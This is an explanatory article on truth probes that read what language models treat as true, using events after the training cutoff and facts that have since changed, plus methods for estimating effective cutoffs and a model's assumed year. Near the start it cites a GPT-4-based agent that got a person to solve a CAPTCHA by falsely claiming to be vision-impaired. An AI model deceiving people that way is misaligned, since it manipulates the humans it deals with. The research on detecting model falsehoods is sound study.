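# Testing what language models believe with events after the training cutoff and facts that have since changed

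## Why does the training cutoff help to separate what a model believes from what is true?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of documents, adjusting billions of internal weights until the program predicts the next word well. Good prediction requires knowledge, since grammar alone isn't enough to finish "Tripoli is a city in", so the weights come to hold a great many facts. The last date the collection covers is the training cutoff. After it, the weights stay the same while facts about the world change, as when a governor leaves office or a company is sold.

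When a language model produces a falsehood, it often lacks the relevant fact, but sometimes it seems to have the fact and outputs something else. For example, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recall in *The Geometry of Truth* that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by claiming to be vision-impaired. Researchers therefore want to find out what a model treats as true without relying on its answers. They usually use a truth probe, a simple classifier that takes numbers from inside the model and returns a score for a statement. "Stored belief" here means what training led a model to treat as true, and the term does not imply that a program has a mind.

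A model's stored beliefs agree with the truth on almost every fact that anyone would put in a test, which makes the two hard to separate. The training cutoff helps because the model had no way to learn what became true after that date, and some statements it learned correctly have since become false.

### Activations and the probe

A model first splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, 60 in Meta's LLaMA 30b, and each layer updates each token's list using the lists of earlier tokens. These intermediate numbers are the activations.

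Information in the model flows only from earlier words to later ones. In "The earth is round", the activations at "The" contain nothing about roundness, while those at "round" can draw on the whole sentence. If the model computes anything like a verdict on the statement, we should look for it at the end of the sentence. To test this, Marks and Tegmark asked a model to judge the false statement that Chicago is in Canada. They then copied in activations from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", one position and one layer at a time. Activations at the last word and the full stop were among the few that moved the verdict from FALSE towards TRUE.

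Call the activations at that spot h, a vector with thousands of entries. A linear truth probe consists of one weight per entry, the vector w, and a constant b. Its score is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, which amounts to measuring how far h lies along one direction. The sigmoid then maps this total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, it maps 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.88, and −2 to 0.12.

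To train the probe, an experimenter collects statements, labels each one y = 1 (true) or y = 0 (false), runs them through the model and saves h for each. An optimizer then picks the w and b that minimize the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which pushes p towards 1 on true statements and towards 0 on false ones. The model does not change, and the probe's only input is h. A simpler method, which needs no optimizer, sets w to the average activation of the true statements minus the average of the false ones. Marks and Tegmark found that this works about as well on larger models.

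The probes' training sets are small, but the results still look good. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fitted their probes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 800 true and 800 false statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that labels 94% of clear-cut test statements correctly, using preprocessed activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

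AUROC, the other common measure, does not depend on where one draws the line between "true" and "false", as accuracy does. It is an average over every possible pair of one true and one false statement, where a pair counts as 1 if the true statement has the higher score, one half if the scores tie and 0 otherwise. If two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks the statements backwards.

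AUROC depends only on the order of the totals, so adding a constant to every total doesn't change it. This is useful because Sturgeon and colleagues report that merely wrapping statements in a chat format shifts the raw scores. But AUROC also ignores how high the scores are overall. A probe that gives every statement 0.95 and a probe that gives every statement 0.5 both get an AUROC of 0.5, though scores of 0.95 suggest conviction and scores of 0.5 suggest doubt.

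### What the labels leave open

A probe learns to predict labels that a person writes. That person needs statements whose truth is beyond dispute and which the model has surely learned, because a probe can hardly find a belief about something the model knows nothing about. These requirements select statements s for which the truth, T(s), matches the model's stored belief, B(s). Replacing every label T(s) with B(s) would therefore leave the training set unchanged, and the optimizer would return the same w and b. Held-out statements of the same sort can't show whether the probe predicts truth or the model's belief either. A score of 0.97 for "Tripoli is a city in Libya" is equally consistent with both.

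*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, by the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), makes the best-known case that probes had not been shown to read belief. They rebuilt Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probes, which are small neural networks rather than linear probes, on LLaMA 30b. They trained the probes on all but one of seven subjects, such as animals or chemical elements, and tested them on the subject left out. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%. On scientific facts it was 81 to 83%, depending on the layer, but when they negated those statements with "not", it fell to between 37 and 41%, worse than chance. Even after they retrained the probes with the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies included, accuracy on the negated scientific facts was only 53 to 60%. The probes had picked up something that usually matched the truth in sentences without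 "not" but did not reliably match it in negated ones.

A second method, contrast-consistent search by Collin Burns and colleagues, did no better. It uses no labels and looks for a score that is opposite for a statement and its negation. When the philosophers tested it on simple sentences, its accuracy was 50 to 57%. In most runs the probe had learned to detect which sentence contained the negation.

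Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual argument holds even if a probe gets a perfect test score. On any set of statements that people can label with confidence, many properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to verify online, being true and commonly believed, or being accepted by the scientific community. A probe for any of these would pass the test. In their analogy, someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reporting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them and invests his own money differently. Similarly, a probe could extract accurate verdicts from activations that the model itself uses in some other way.

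Jacqueline Harding set three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use the pattern, and it must be possible for the pattern to be wrong. Training cutoffs matter most for the last condition. To test it, an experimenter needs cases where the model is mistaken and the content of the mistake is known in advance. A test set of capitals and chemical elements contains hardly any such cases.

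The experimental half of the critique has weakened, at least for simple facts. Probes generalized better when Marks and Tegmark trained them on statements together with their negations. On the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculated that one could score only 0.49 on the Spanish test from the wording alone, compared with 0.97 for the published probes. There is also evidence that models use the information the probes detect. When Marks and Tegmark shifted a 13-billion-parameter model's activations along one probe's direction, its verdicts on false statements moved 85% of the way to its normal verdicts on true ones.

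Probes still fail on some kinds of statements. A probe trained only on "x is larger than y" scored 0.07 on "x is smaller than y" in the 13-billion-parameter model, which means its judgments were almost perfectly reversed. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.55. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that linear probes are reliable mainly when the model only has to recall a fact, and that they fail when judging the statement takes intermediate steps. Fortunately, statements about who holds an office require only recall.

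There has been little progress on the conceptual half of the problem. Marks and Tegmark say that their uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Three years later, Sturgeon and colleagues still acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear, instead of belief. Settling this requires a different kind of statement, not better probes trained on the same kind.

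### Events the model missed and facts that expired

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) list conditions that a belief-like representation should meet. For the accuracy condition, they exclude future world events because nobody can label them yet. But once an election has taken place, an experimenter can look up the result, even if the model's training data ended too early to include it.

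The training cutoff provides many examples of two kinds of statement that an ordinary accuracy test leaves out, both mentioned in their footnotes. One is a claim about which a model could not reasonably hold a firm belief, such as that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. The other is a claim that the model probably gets wrong, which they expect to be rare for highly capable models.

A model has no settled belief about an event after its training cutoff, just as it has none about whether the number of stars is even. For example, a model whose data end in September 2022 can at best predict whether the statement "Josh Shapiro won Pennsylvania's 2022 election for governor" is true. The election result is on record, though, while nobody knows whether the number of stars is even.

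A fact that has changed since the training cutoff provides a false belief to test. "The governor of Pennsylvania is Tom Wolf" was correct in September 2022, and the model had every opportunity to learn it, but it is now outdated. The experimenter knows both what the model's old belief is and when it stopped being true. A single election, such as the one that chose Wolf's successor, can produce both an outdated fact and a post-cutoff event, but they test different things. Only the outdated fact can show that a probe tracks the model's belief rather than the truth, while the post-cutoff event shows how a probe behaves when the model has no belief about the statement.

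Another way to make a model contradict the truth is to have it play a role. Sturgeon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 speak as Darwin and other historical figures, then used a probe to score claims that the figure would have accepted but modern science rejects, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Even after they fine-tuned the model on in-character answers, the probe's scores for those claims rose by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. This suggests that a role changes what the model outputs far more than what it treats as true. Outdated facts require no role-play or tampering, because the model learned them in ordinary training, the same way it learned everything it gets right.

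For both kinds of item, a probe cannot extract facts from after the cutoff, such as a later election result. The activations h depend on the sentence and the weights, and the weights contain nothing from after the training data ended. If a probe nonetheless ranks post-cutoff events well, the outcomes were predictable, the training data included later documents, or the probe learned the answers from its own labels. The last explanation is the easiest to overlook. A probe trained on current facts about American governors can learn from its labels to associate "Shapiro" with "true", even if the model's training data never described him as governor. Training the probe only on facts that were settled before the cutoff and have not changed since avoids this problem.

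### Dated and undated wording

Whether "The governor of Pennsylvania is Tom Wolf" is true depends on the date. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) treats a fact of this kind as a function of time. For the governor of Pennsylvania, the function's value is Wolf in 2021 and Shapiro in 2024, and a question is complete only if it specifies both the fact and the date.

If the statement is undated, a high score for Wolf may not be an error. The score can be correct for September 2022, and the experimenter labels the statement "false" because it is no longer true at the time of the test. Such statements help show what the model has stored, but a high score on one is not a good reason to call the probe wrong.

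"In 2024 the governor of Pennsylvania is Tom Wolf" is false no matter when it is evaluated. Adding the year keeps the truth label from changing, but it also turns the item into a forecast, because a model without data from 2024 must either extrapolate or ignore the year. The stored belief was about 2022, and what it implies for 2024 depends on what else the model has learned. "In 2021 the governor of Pennsylvania was Tom Wolf" makes a good control because it stays true whatever happens later.

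Teaching chat models about dates makes these tests harder to interpret. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models of that name, describes 1,000 tuning examples based on questions such as how long ago Barack Obama became president, each stored with the date of the question and the date of the event. A model tuned this way may take an undated "is" to refer to an assumed present, which may not be the last month of its training data.

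### The governor of Pennsylvania

Elbadry and colleagues recorded that the smallest Llama-2 chat model answered "Wolf" when asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024. Tom Wolf had won his second term in November 2018, but Josh Shapiro won the election to succeed him on November 8, 2022, and took office on January 17, 2023. Shapiro won again on November 3, 2026, so his name is still the right answer if the question gives no year.

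The sentence "In 2024 the governor of Pennsylvania is …" can be completed with Wolf, Shapiro, Mastriano or Thomas Tuchel, a German football coach with no connection to the office. The table gives the scores to expect from a probe that follows world truth, stored belief, ignorance or plausibility. The numbers are illustrative, not measured, and in the AUROC rows only their order matters. Plausibility has two columns because it depends on how much background knowledge is used to judge it.

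| Name in the statement | World truth | Stored belief | Ignorance | Plausibility, term limit overlooked | Plausibility, term limit applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Wolf | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Josh Shapiro | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Doug Mastriano | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Thomas Tuchel | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| AUROC if Shapiro counts as true | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
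| AUROC if Wolf counts as true | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The last two rows show the same scores graded against the answers for 2024 and against those for September 2022. The two sets of answers would be identical on an ordinary test set, but they differ here, so a probe that tracks what is true does better than one that tracks the model's memory when graded against the 2024 answers, and worse when graded against the 2022 answers.

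If the model doesn't know the answer, the result is 0.5 under both keys. A probe that firmly rejected all four names would give the same result, so one has to look at the probe's scores to tell the two cases apart. Even a score of 0.5 is hard to interpret, because in a two-way probe it means only that the activations fall on the dividing line. Some researchers therefore give their probes a third output for statements that the model can neither affirm nor deny.

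A probe might instead follow plausibility, which can be hard to distinguish from truth or stored belief. If it takes the term limit into account, it gets exactly the same AUROCs as a probe that follows world truth, and if it overlooks the term limit, it matches a probe that follows stored belief under the old key. The set includes Mastriano, the Republican nominee, and Tuchel, a football coach, to detect this. Neither man was ever governor, so a probe that follows truth or stored belief should score them alike, while a probe that follows plausibility should score Mastriano far higher.

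The term limit makes Pennsylvania a flawed example. Under Article IV, section 3 of the state constitution, reproduced in 50 Constitutions' *Terms of office of Governor; number of terms*, a term lasts four years from the third Tuesday of January, and a governor may succeed himself for one additional term. Wolf was already serving his second term, so anyone who knew the rule in September 2022 could predict that he would be gone by the end of January 2023, and could narrow his likely successors to two people. A low score for Wolf and a high one for Shapiro would therefore not show that a probe had detected anything beyond the model's training data. The 0.95 for Wolf in the stored-belief column also rests on the assumption that the model carries its 2022 answer forward to 2024 without working out what the constitution implies. Llama-2's reply suggests that it did so, though a reply that took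 no account of the year would look the same. An officeholder who died or resigned without warning would make a better test, since neither the departure nor the successor's name could be inferred from the training data.

A stated cutoff may not cover all of a model's training data. According to Microsoft Azure's model card *Llama 2 7b*, the pretraining data stop in September 2022, but some of the data used for later tuning run to July 2023. By then Shapiro had been governor for six months. The chat model still answered Wolf, but the September date alone does not prove that its training data never mentioned Shapiro as governor.

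## How can one establish which facts a model could not have known?

Developers publish a training cutoff to show users roughly how current a model's answers are. The date does not guarantee that the training data contains nothing newer, or that the model learned everything older. A probe experiment about a post-cutoff event requires that the model was not exposed to any information about the outcome, while one about an outdated fact requires that the model learned the old answer and missed the change.

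### Why the stated date is a poor guide

People keep writing about an event for years, so when a developer gathers training data there is still little text about the latest months. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, the training data of Claude Sonnet 4.5 run to July 2025, but the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. A later version of the page puts the two dates five months apart for Sonnet 4.6 and in the same month for Opus 4.7. An experimenter who knows only the later date can't tell how sparsely the training data cover the final months.

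Developers can also add newer text late, so that a model is trained on it during only part of the process. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that, to move the cutoff forward, Meta added more recent web pages in the later stages of pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text.

After pre-training, developers tune a model on conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a stated cutoff may refer only to pre-training, in which case later ratings can leak a little newer information. This is a risk with Llama-2, whose tuning data are newer than its pre-training data. Chat services can also leak facts through the system prompt, the standing instructions they place before every conversation. For example, when Claude's cutoff was November 2024, a system prompt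 for it reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Researchers who run downloaded weights can leave out the system prompt, but the model keeps any newer information it learned in tuning.

### Perplexity on dated documents

A model usually predicts text that it has trained on better than text that it hasn't. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used this to estimate what they called the effective cutoff. Their measure was perplexity, which for a document of N tokens is

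perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. If it predicted every token with certainty, its perplexity would be 1.

"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" used monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. For each month, it computed the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each article, dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of values, and averaged the rest. It defined the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month with the lowest average.

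The method worked in the easiest case to check, three models trained on the Pile. This public collection includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, and all three models had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia text from that month. But RedPajama, whose training data include a copy from March 2023, had its lowest perplexity on text from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched those data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia text dated from before 2023. Recent web crawls contain a lot of old text, including copies of Wikipedia pages on other sites, and deduplication filters miss many of these copies. FalconRW's developers excluded wikipedia.org from its training data, but the model still best matched Wikipedia as it stood around January 2020.

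A model may have trained on later text even if its perplexity is lowest on text from an earlier date. RedPajama's training data included the 2023 articles, but older versions far outnumbered them. Similarly, a model could have trained on a hundred pages that name the old governor and two that name the new one. A post-cutoff test needs the date after which the training data contains no information about events. Perplexity doesn't provide that date, because it only shows which period's text dominates.

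The method also can't date individual facts, because the results became unstable with only 50 documents. It remains useful for comparing models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) applies it to five more models and also estimates the cutoff from verb tense.

### Accuracy on dated questions

One can also ask a model about events in date order and see where its answers stop being right. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports, and the researchers kept those whose answers nobody could have known before the event. They accepted a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024, and rejected one about the date of Rosh Hashanah in 2022.

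Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters. An algorithm then searched for changepoints, dates at which the average grade clearly changed. The algorithm can find several partial cutoffs in one model because it doesn't assume that there is only one changepoint.

xAI's Grok-4 averaged 1.67 until November 2024, the month that xAI gives as its cutoff, and then fell off quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024 and 0.05 afterwards, against a stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model may have had its main training on data up to early 2023, followed by updates on a more limited supply.

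The paper's results give some reason to doubt this explanation. At least eleven models from nine developers have a changepoint between February 19 and 26, 2023. Nine companies probably did not all end a training stage in the same week, so perhaps the questions became harder at that point, or a data source they all use began to provide less material. Whatever the cause, Claude Sonnet 4 knows only some events from the nearly two years before its last changepoint, so no single date separates the events it knows from those it doesn't.

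The gap between stated and measured dates varies widely. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, Pęzik and colleagues found one drop, in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff they list. When they asked the model for its cutoff, the answer was September 2021. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measured the date after which models stop recalling which way the market moved in a given month. Of the seven models with both a published cutoff and a measurable one, five stopped three to eight months before their published date, one matched it, and one continued for a month past it.

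A model may refuse to answer a news question even if the answer was in its pre-training data. The LLMLagBench prompt includes an instruction to write "I don't know" when the model doesn't know, and tuning can make a model refuse any question about events after a certain date. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of questions about events after its last changepoint. Pęzik and colleagues count refusals separately, but the count can't show what the model would have answered.

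### Knowing an answer and claiming to know it

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, did not give models the option of refusing to answer. Their benchmark, FinDendro, contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly economic figures (such as inflation), month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and interest-rate decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

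Each fact appears in four multiple-choice prompts, which the model answers with a letter. The first is a plain question, such as what US inflation was in June 2023, with the options 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. The second, a recall prompt, lists every value twice, once with the statement "I know this value" and once as a guess by someone who doesn't know it, so the model's choice shows both its answer and whether it claims to know it. The third is a request to predict the value, again with paired options, and the fourth adds an instruction to assume that today is the last day of the previous month.

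Financial figures are easy to guess because they often barely move. Simply repeating the previous month's value would pick the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues left these out when they scored knowledge, which leaves 1,007. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months. For its 333 decisions they therefore averaged the accuracy on rises, cuts and unchanged rates with equal weight, so that a model that always answers "unchanged" scores only a third. With four options for each number and three for each decision, guessing should give

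(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27.

One method puts the end of a model's knowledge at the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stayed above a threshold. The threshold is halfway between chance and the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020. For a model that scored 0.75 for those years, the threshold would be 0.51.

| Model | Correct on the plain prompt | Claims to know | Correct on facts it says it doesn't know | Knowledge ends | Stated cutoff |
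|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | July–September 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | July–September 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | January–March 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | April–June 2021 | December 2023 |

GPT-5's stated cutoff is accurate, but it often claims not to know earlier facts that it can answer correctly. The percentages for claims cover all 2,226 facts, including the easily guessed ones, so a fairer comparison uses only the 1,340 scored facts. GPT-5 said it did not know 46% of the scored facts from before its knowledge ended, yet it answered three quarters of that 46% correctly on the plain prompt. It said it did not know any of the later facts and answered 33% of them correctly, which is not far above chance. Extrapolating a trend could explain the small excess.

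For example, when asked for Intel's closing price for January 2021, GPT-5 chose the option that disclaims knowledge and "guessed" $55.51, which is exactly right. The memory may be faint, since picking a value out of four is easier than producing it unaided. Even so, it is a problem for a probe experiment, because whatever lets the model pick the right option may also show up in the activations.

Llama-3.3-70B has the opposite fault. Its accuracy falls to chance after mid-2021, two and a half years before the stated cutoff, yet it continues to claim knowledge until early 2023. It may still know other kinds of facts about 2022. On news questions, Pęzik and colleagues found its changepoints in February and September 2023, and Jia found that the closely related Llama 3.1 70B recalls market directions up to Meta's stated cutoff. The results probably differ because few documents give a share's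 exact month-end price, while thousands report an election. A cutoff measured on one kind of fact is a poor guide to another, so a test about officeholders needs a cutoff measured on facts about officeholders.

### Telling a model to forget

Telling a model to answer as of a past date does not seem to make it ignorant of what happened later. When FinDendro tested this with GPT-5, the instruction cut the model's claims to know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. If such instructions worked, experimenters could use any fact in history.

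Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, found the same problem with nearly 500 forecasting questions and nine models. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, and scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in this score between questions whose outcomes came before every model's cutoff and questions whose outcomes came after all of them.

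The later questions may have been harder. To rule this out, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is September 2024, scored 0.204. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepSeek's later cutoff. But FinDendro places the end of DeepSeek's financial knowledge in the same quarter as GPT-5's, which weakens that explanation. The design is still good, because a difference between two models on the same questions can't be due to one set of questions being harder.

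### How leaked items distort a probe's score

An item leaks if the model knows the answer but the experimenter believes it can't. Suppose that a probe tracks only the model's stored beliefs, giving 0.9 to statements that fit them, 0.1 to statements that contradict them, and 0.5 to statements about which the model has no belief.

If a probe is tested on ten events from after the stated cutoff, with one true and one false statement about each, there are 100 ways to pair a true statement with a false one. If no event has leaked, every statement scores 0.5, so every pair is tied and the AUROC is 0.50, as it should be. If the model did learn about two of the events, the statements about the other eight still form 64 tied pairs, which count half each, and the true statement scores higher in the remaining 36 pairs. The AUROC is then (32 + 36) / 100 = 0.68. An experimenter who trusted the cutoff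 would conclude that the probe detects truths the model never learned.

Leaks affect outdated facts differently. Suppose a test covers ten offices, and each has a true statement naming the current holder and a false one naming the previous holder. If the model missed every change, the probe ranks the false statement above the true one in all ten pairs.

| Leaked items out of ten | AUROC on post-cutoff events | AUROC on outdated facts, graded by today's answers |
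|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Every row uses the same probe, which reports the model's belief correctly on every item. Yet when half of the outdated facts have leaked, the probe appears to perform at chance. When eight have leaked, it appears to track the current facts rather than the model's beliefs.

Jia documents a real case, using a question instead of a probe. Jia removed the date from a set of economic figures and asked the model to work it out. One model seemed to succeed for 11 of 16 months after its supposed cutoff, or 69%. But nine of the 17 months in the test period fell before the model's measured cutoff. It correctly dated three of the eight months it hadn't seen, or 38%. These are small numbers, but a reader of the uncorrected figure would have mistaken a good deal of memory for inference.

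### Choosing the items

Experimenters need to leave wide margins around the stated cutoff of a model such as Llama-3.3-70B, which Sturgeon and colleagues used for their role-play probes. Its knowledge of news becomes sparser from February 2023, its stated cutoff is December 2023, and Meta released it on December 6, 2024. Paleka and colleagues recommend a buffer of a few months after a stated cutoff. They note that the release date is a strict upper limit for models with downloadable weights, because the weights don't change afterwards. A cautious experimenter would choose officeholders who were well established before 2023 and lost office after the release. This excludes almost two years of news that the model may or may not know, but leaves two years of changes since the release.

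Margins make leaks rarer, but the experimenter should still test recall item by item. For an outdated fact, the experimenter should check that the model reliably gives the old answer and doesn't pick the new one when it has to choose. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark about the 2025 redrawing of Vietnam's administrative map, finds that most models that know of the reform still answer a plain question from the old map by default, so they look outdated. The same models look up to date when the question names the reform. An item therefore counts as unknown to the model only if the model also fails when the question mentions that something has changed.

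Screening out the questions a model answers correctly can bias the test set, because some correct answers are guesses. For example, if the favorite won 70 of 100 two-candidate elections, a model that knows none of the results but always picks the favorite gets 70 right. Discarding those leaves only the 30 upsets. A probe that scores each favorite 0.7 and each outsider 0.3 has an AUROC of 0.70 on all 100 elections but 0 on the upsets. It is safer to screen with details that are hard to guess, such as the winner's share of the vote, and to keep the items for which the model gets those details wrong. Running the items through an older model that can't know the results also gives a rough estimate of how many correct answers come from guessing.

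A test should exclude changes that were scheduled or announced before the model's cutoff, since the training data may point to the outcome. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, excludes any question that was already open before a model's cutoff. This rule would exclude the 2022 election in Pennsylvania for Llama-2, because the campaign was already under way at the model's cutoff in September 2022.

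Events announced in advance can make it hard to establish what a model knew. Paleka and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, replied that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November, it supplied the correct date, November 15. The model could clearly produce the date despite its first reply, but they can't say whether it was a memory or a guess, because the press was already discussing a November visit in October.

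Even an unexpected departure from office is suitable only if the successor is also unexpected. When a president dies, anyone can predict that the vice president will take over. It also helps to choose facts that changed once and stayed changed, as the question-writing instructions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) specify. If a former officeholder returns, the outdated answer becomes correct again.

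Finally, the wording of a statement written after an event can reveal whether it is true. News reports mostly describe things that happened, often in odd detail, and invented alternatives tend to read differently. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of one set of yes-or-no questions generated from news articles, by exploiting shortcuts in the questions. A probe could do the same, so the true and false statements should share every word except the name, and both names should belong to people who could plausibly have got the job. One can check for remaining shortcuts by training a classifier on the wording alone, which should score about 0.5 on items it hasn't seen.

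## What year does a model take it to be, and how does it treat later news?

A high probe score for "The governor of Pennsylvania is Tom Wolf" may or may not reflect a mistake, depending on what year the model takes it to be. A language model has no clock, so it can only infer the current year from the prompt or from what it learned in training.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, an August 2026 paper by Suze van Adrichem, Aditi Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University, describes two ways of measuring which year a model assumes it is. The two measurements give nearly the same year after ordinary fine-tuning, but they diverge when someone tries to change the assumed year.

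### Reading the year from grammar, or asking for it

English text that begins "In 1960 there" usually goes on with "was" or "were". After "In 2040 there", the likely words are "will", "is" and "are". Somewhere in between, the model's preferred verb flips. Let p_y(past) be the total probability that the model gives to "was" and "were" after "In y there", and p_y(future) the total for "is", "are" and "will". The associative year is then

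the first year y for which p_y(past) < p_y(future).

Present and future forms count together because "In 2025 there is" can continue with "an election scheduled". The five words take up more than 90% of the probability on average in every model tested, so ignoring other words leaves out little of it. The flip also appears in other sentences, including ones where the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019".

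The declared year is the year a model outputs when a prompt asks for the current year. Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten such prompts, such as a request for a story that starts with the current year, and averaged the answers.

In 13 base models, which have had no tuning on conversations, the associative year was off from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. The table shows six of the 13 models.

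| Base model | Training cutoff | Lowest perplexity | Associative year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | January or February 2023 | January 2020 | 2021 |
| RedPajama-7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

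The comparison slightly understates the accuracy of perplexity, which shows what period dominates a model's Wikipedia text rather than when the data end. For Pythia, perplexity correctly gives March 2020, but the comparison counts this as a six-month error. Still, the tense method needs no collection of dated documents, and its estimates for the newer models are much closer to the cutoff.

The associative year is too coarse for choosing test items, though. It fell before the cutoff year in eight of the 13 models, matched it in four and came after it in one. With an error of a year in either direction, a tester can't tell whether a model saw the news of a particular election. Adding a month to the prompt cut the average error only to 0.75 years, and more than half of the remaining error came from OLMo2-7B, whose tense flipped at January 2029.

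### Where the two years come from

The developers of the OLMo2 models published their training data, so researchers can look there for the source of the flip. Pre-training had two stages, the first on a large collection of web text and the second on a smaller, curated one. Van Adrichem and colleagues sampled both and counted how often each verb directly follows "In [year] there". In these counts, the past tense loses its lead in 2020 for the first stage and in 2024 for the second. The 7-billion-parameter model's associative year was 2022 after the first stage and 2024 after the second. Since a table of word counts also has an associative year, having one isn't enough to show that a model has an opinion about the date. The flip shows which verbs go with which years in the training text, but not whether the model uses anything like that association to interpret "The governor is".

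Before any tuning on conversations, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 gave different answers for the current year depending on the prompt, with an average of 2011 and a standard deviation of 15 years. After tuning, it answered 2023 every time.

To see why, the Stanford group changed the tuning data. They first removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The tuned model's answers were consistent with one another, but they put the year at 2021. Next, the group kept all the examples and added 200 to every four-digit number, and the tuned model gave the year as 2223. Training to follow instructions therefore seems to make the answers consistent, while the years in the tuning conversations seem to largely determine which year the model gives.

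The group also looked for the two years inside OLMo2-7B. For the tense, they ran the model on pairs of prompts such as "In 1890, there" and "In 2150, there". They measured how far the second prompt's activations lay along a chosen direction, at one layer and at the last token of the year, and copied only that value into the run on the first prompt. If the direction encodes the information the model uses to pick a tense, the model should then continue the first prompt as though it were about the future. The group used an optimizer to search for the direction that made these swaps succeed on 20,480 training pairs, then tested that direction on 1,024 other pairs.

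They found a direction that worked at layers 4 to 22. A random direction succeeded in 14% of the tests, which matches the share of pairs where the tense was not supposed to change. In a copy of the network with random weights, the method never succeeded. Copying the value from prompts without a year, such as "In Amsterdam there", mostly failed, succeeding in at most 46% of cases.

In one control, the value came from a number in a sum, such as the 1789 in "732 − 1 + 1789 is". The swap worked more than 90% of the time at five early layers, but only 15% of the time at layer 24. Apparently, only the later layers distinguish real years from other numbers that look like years.

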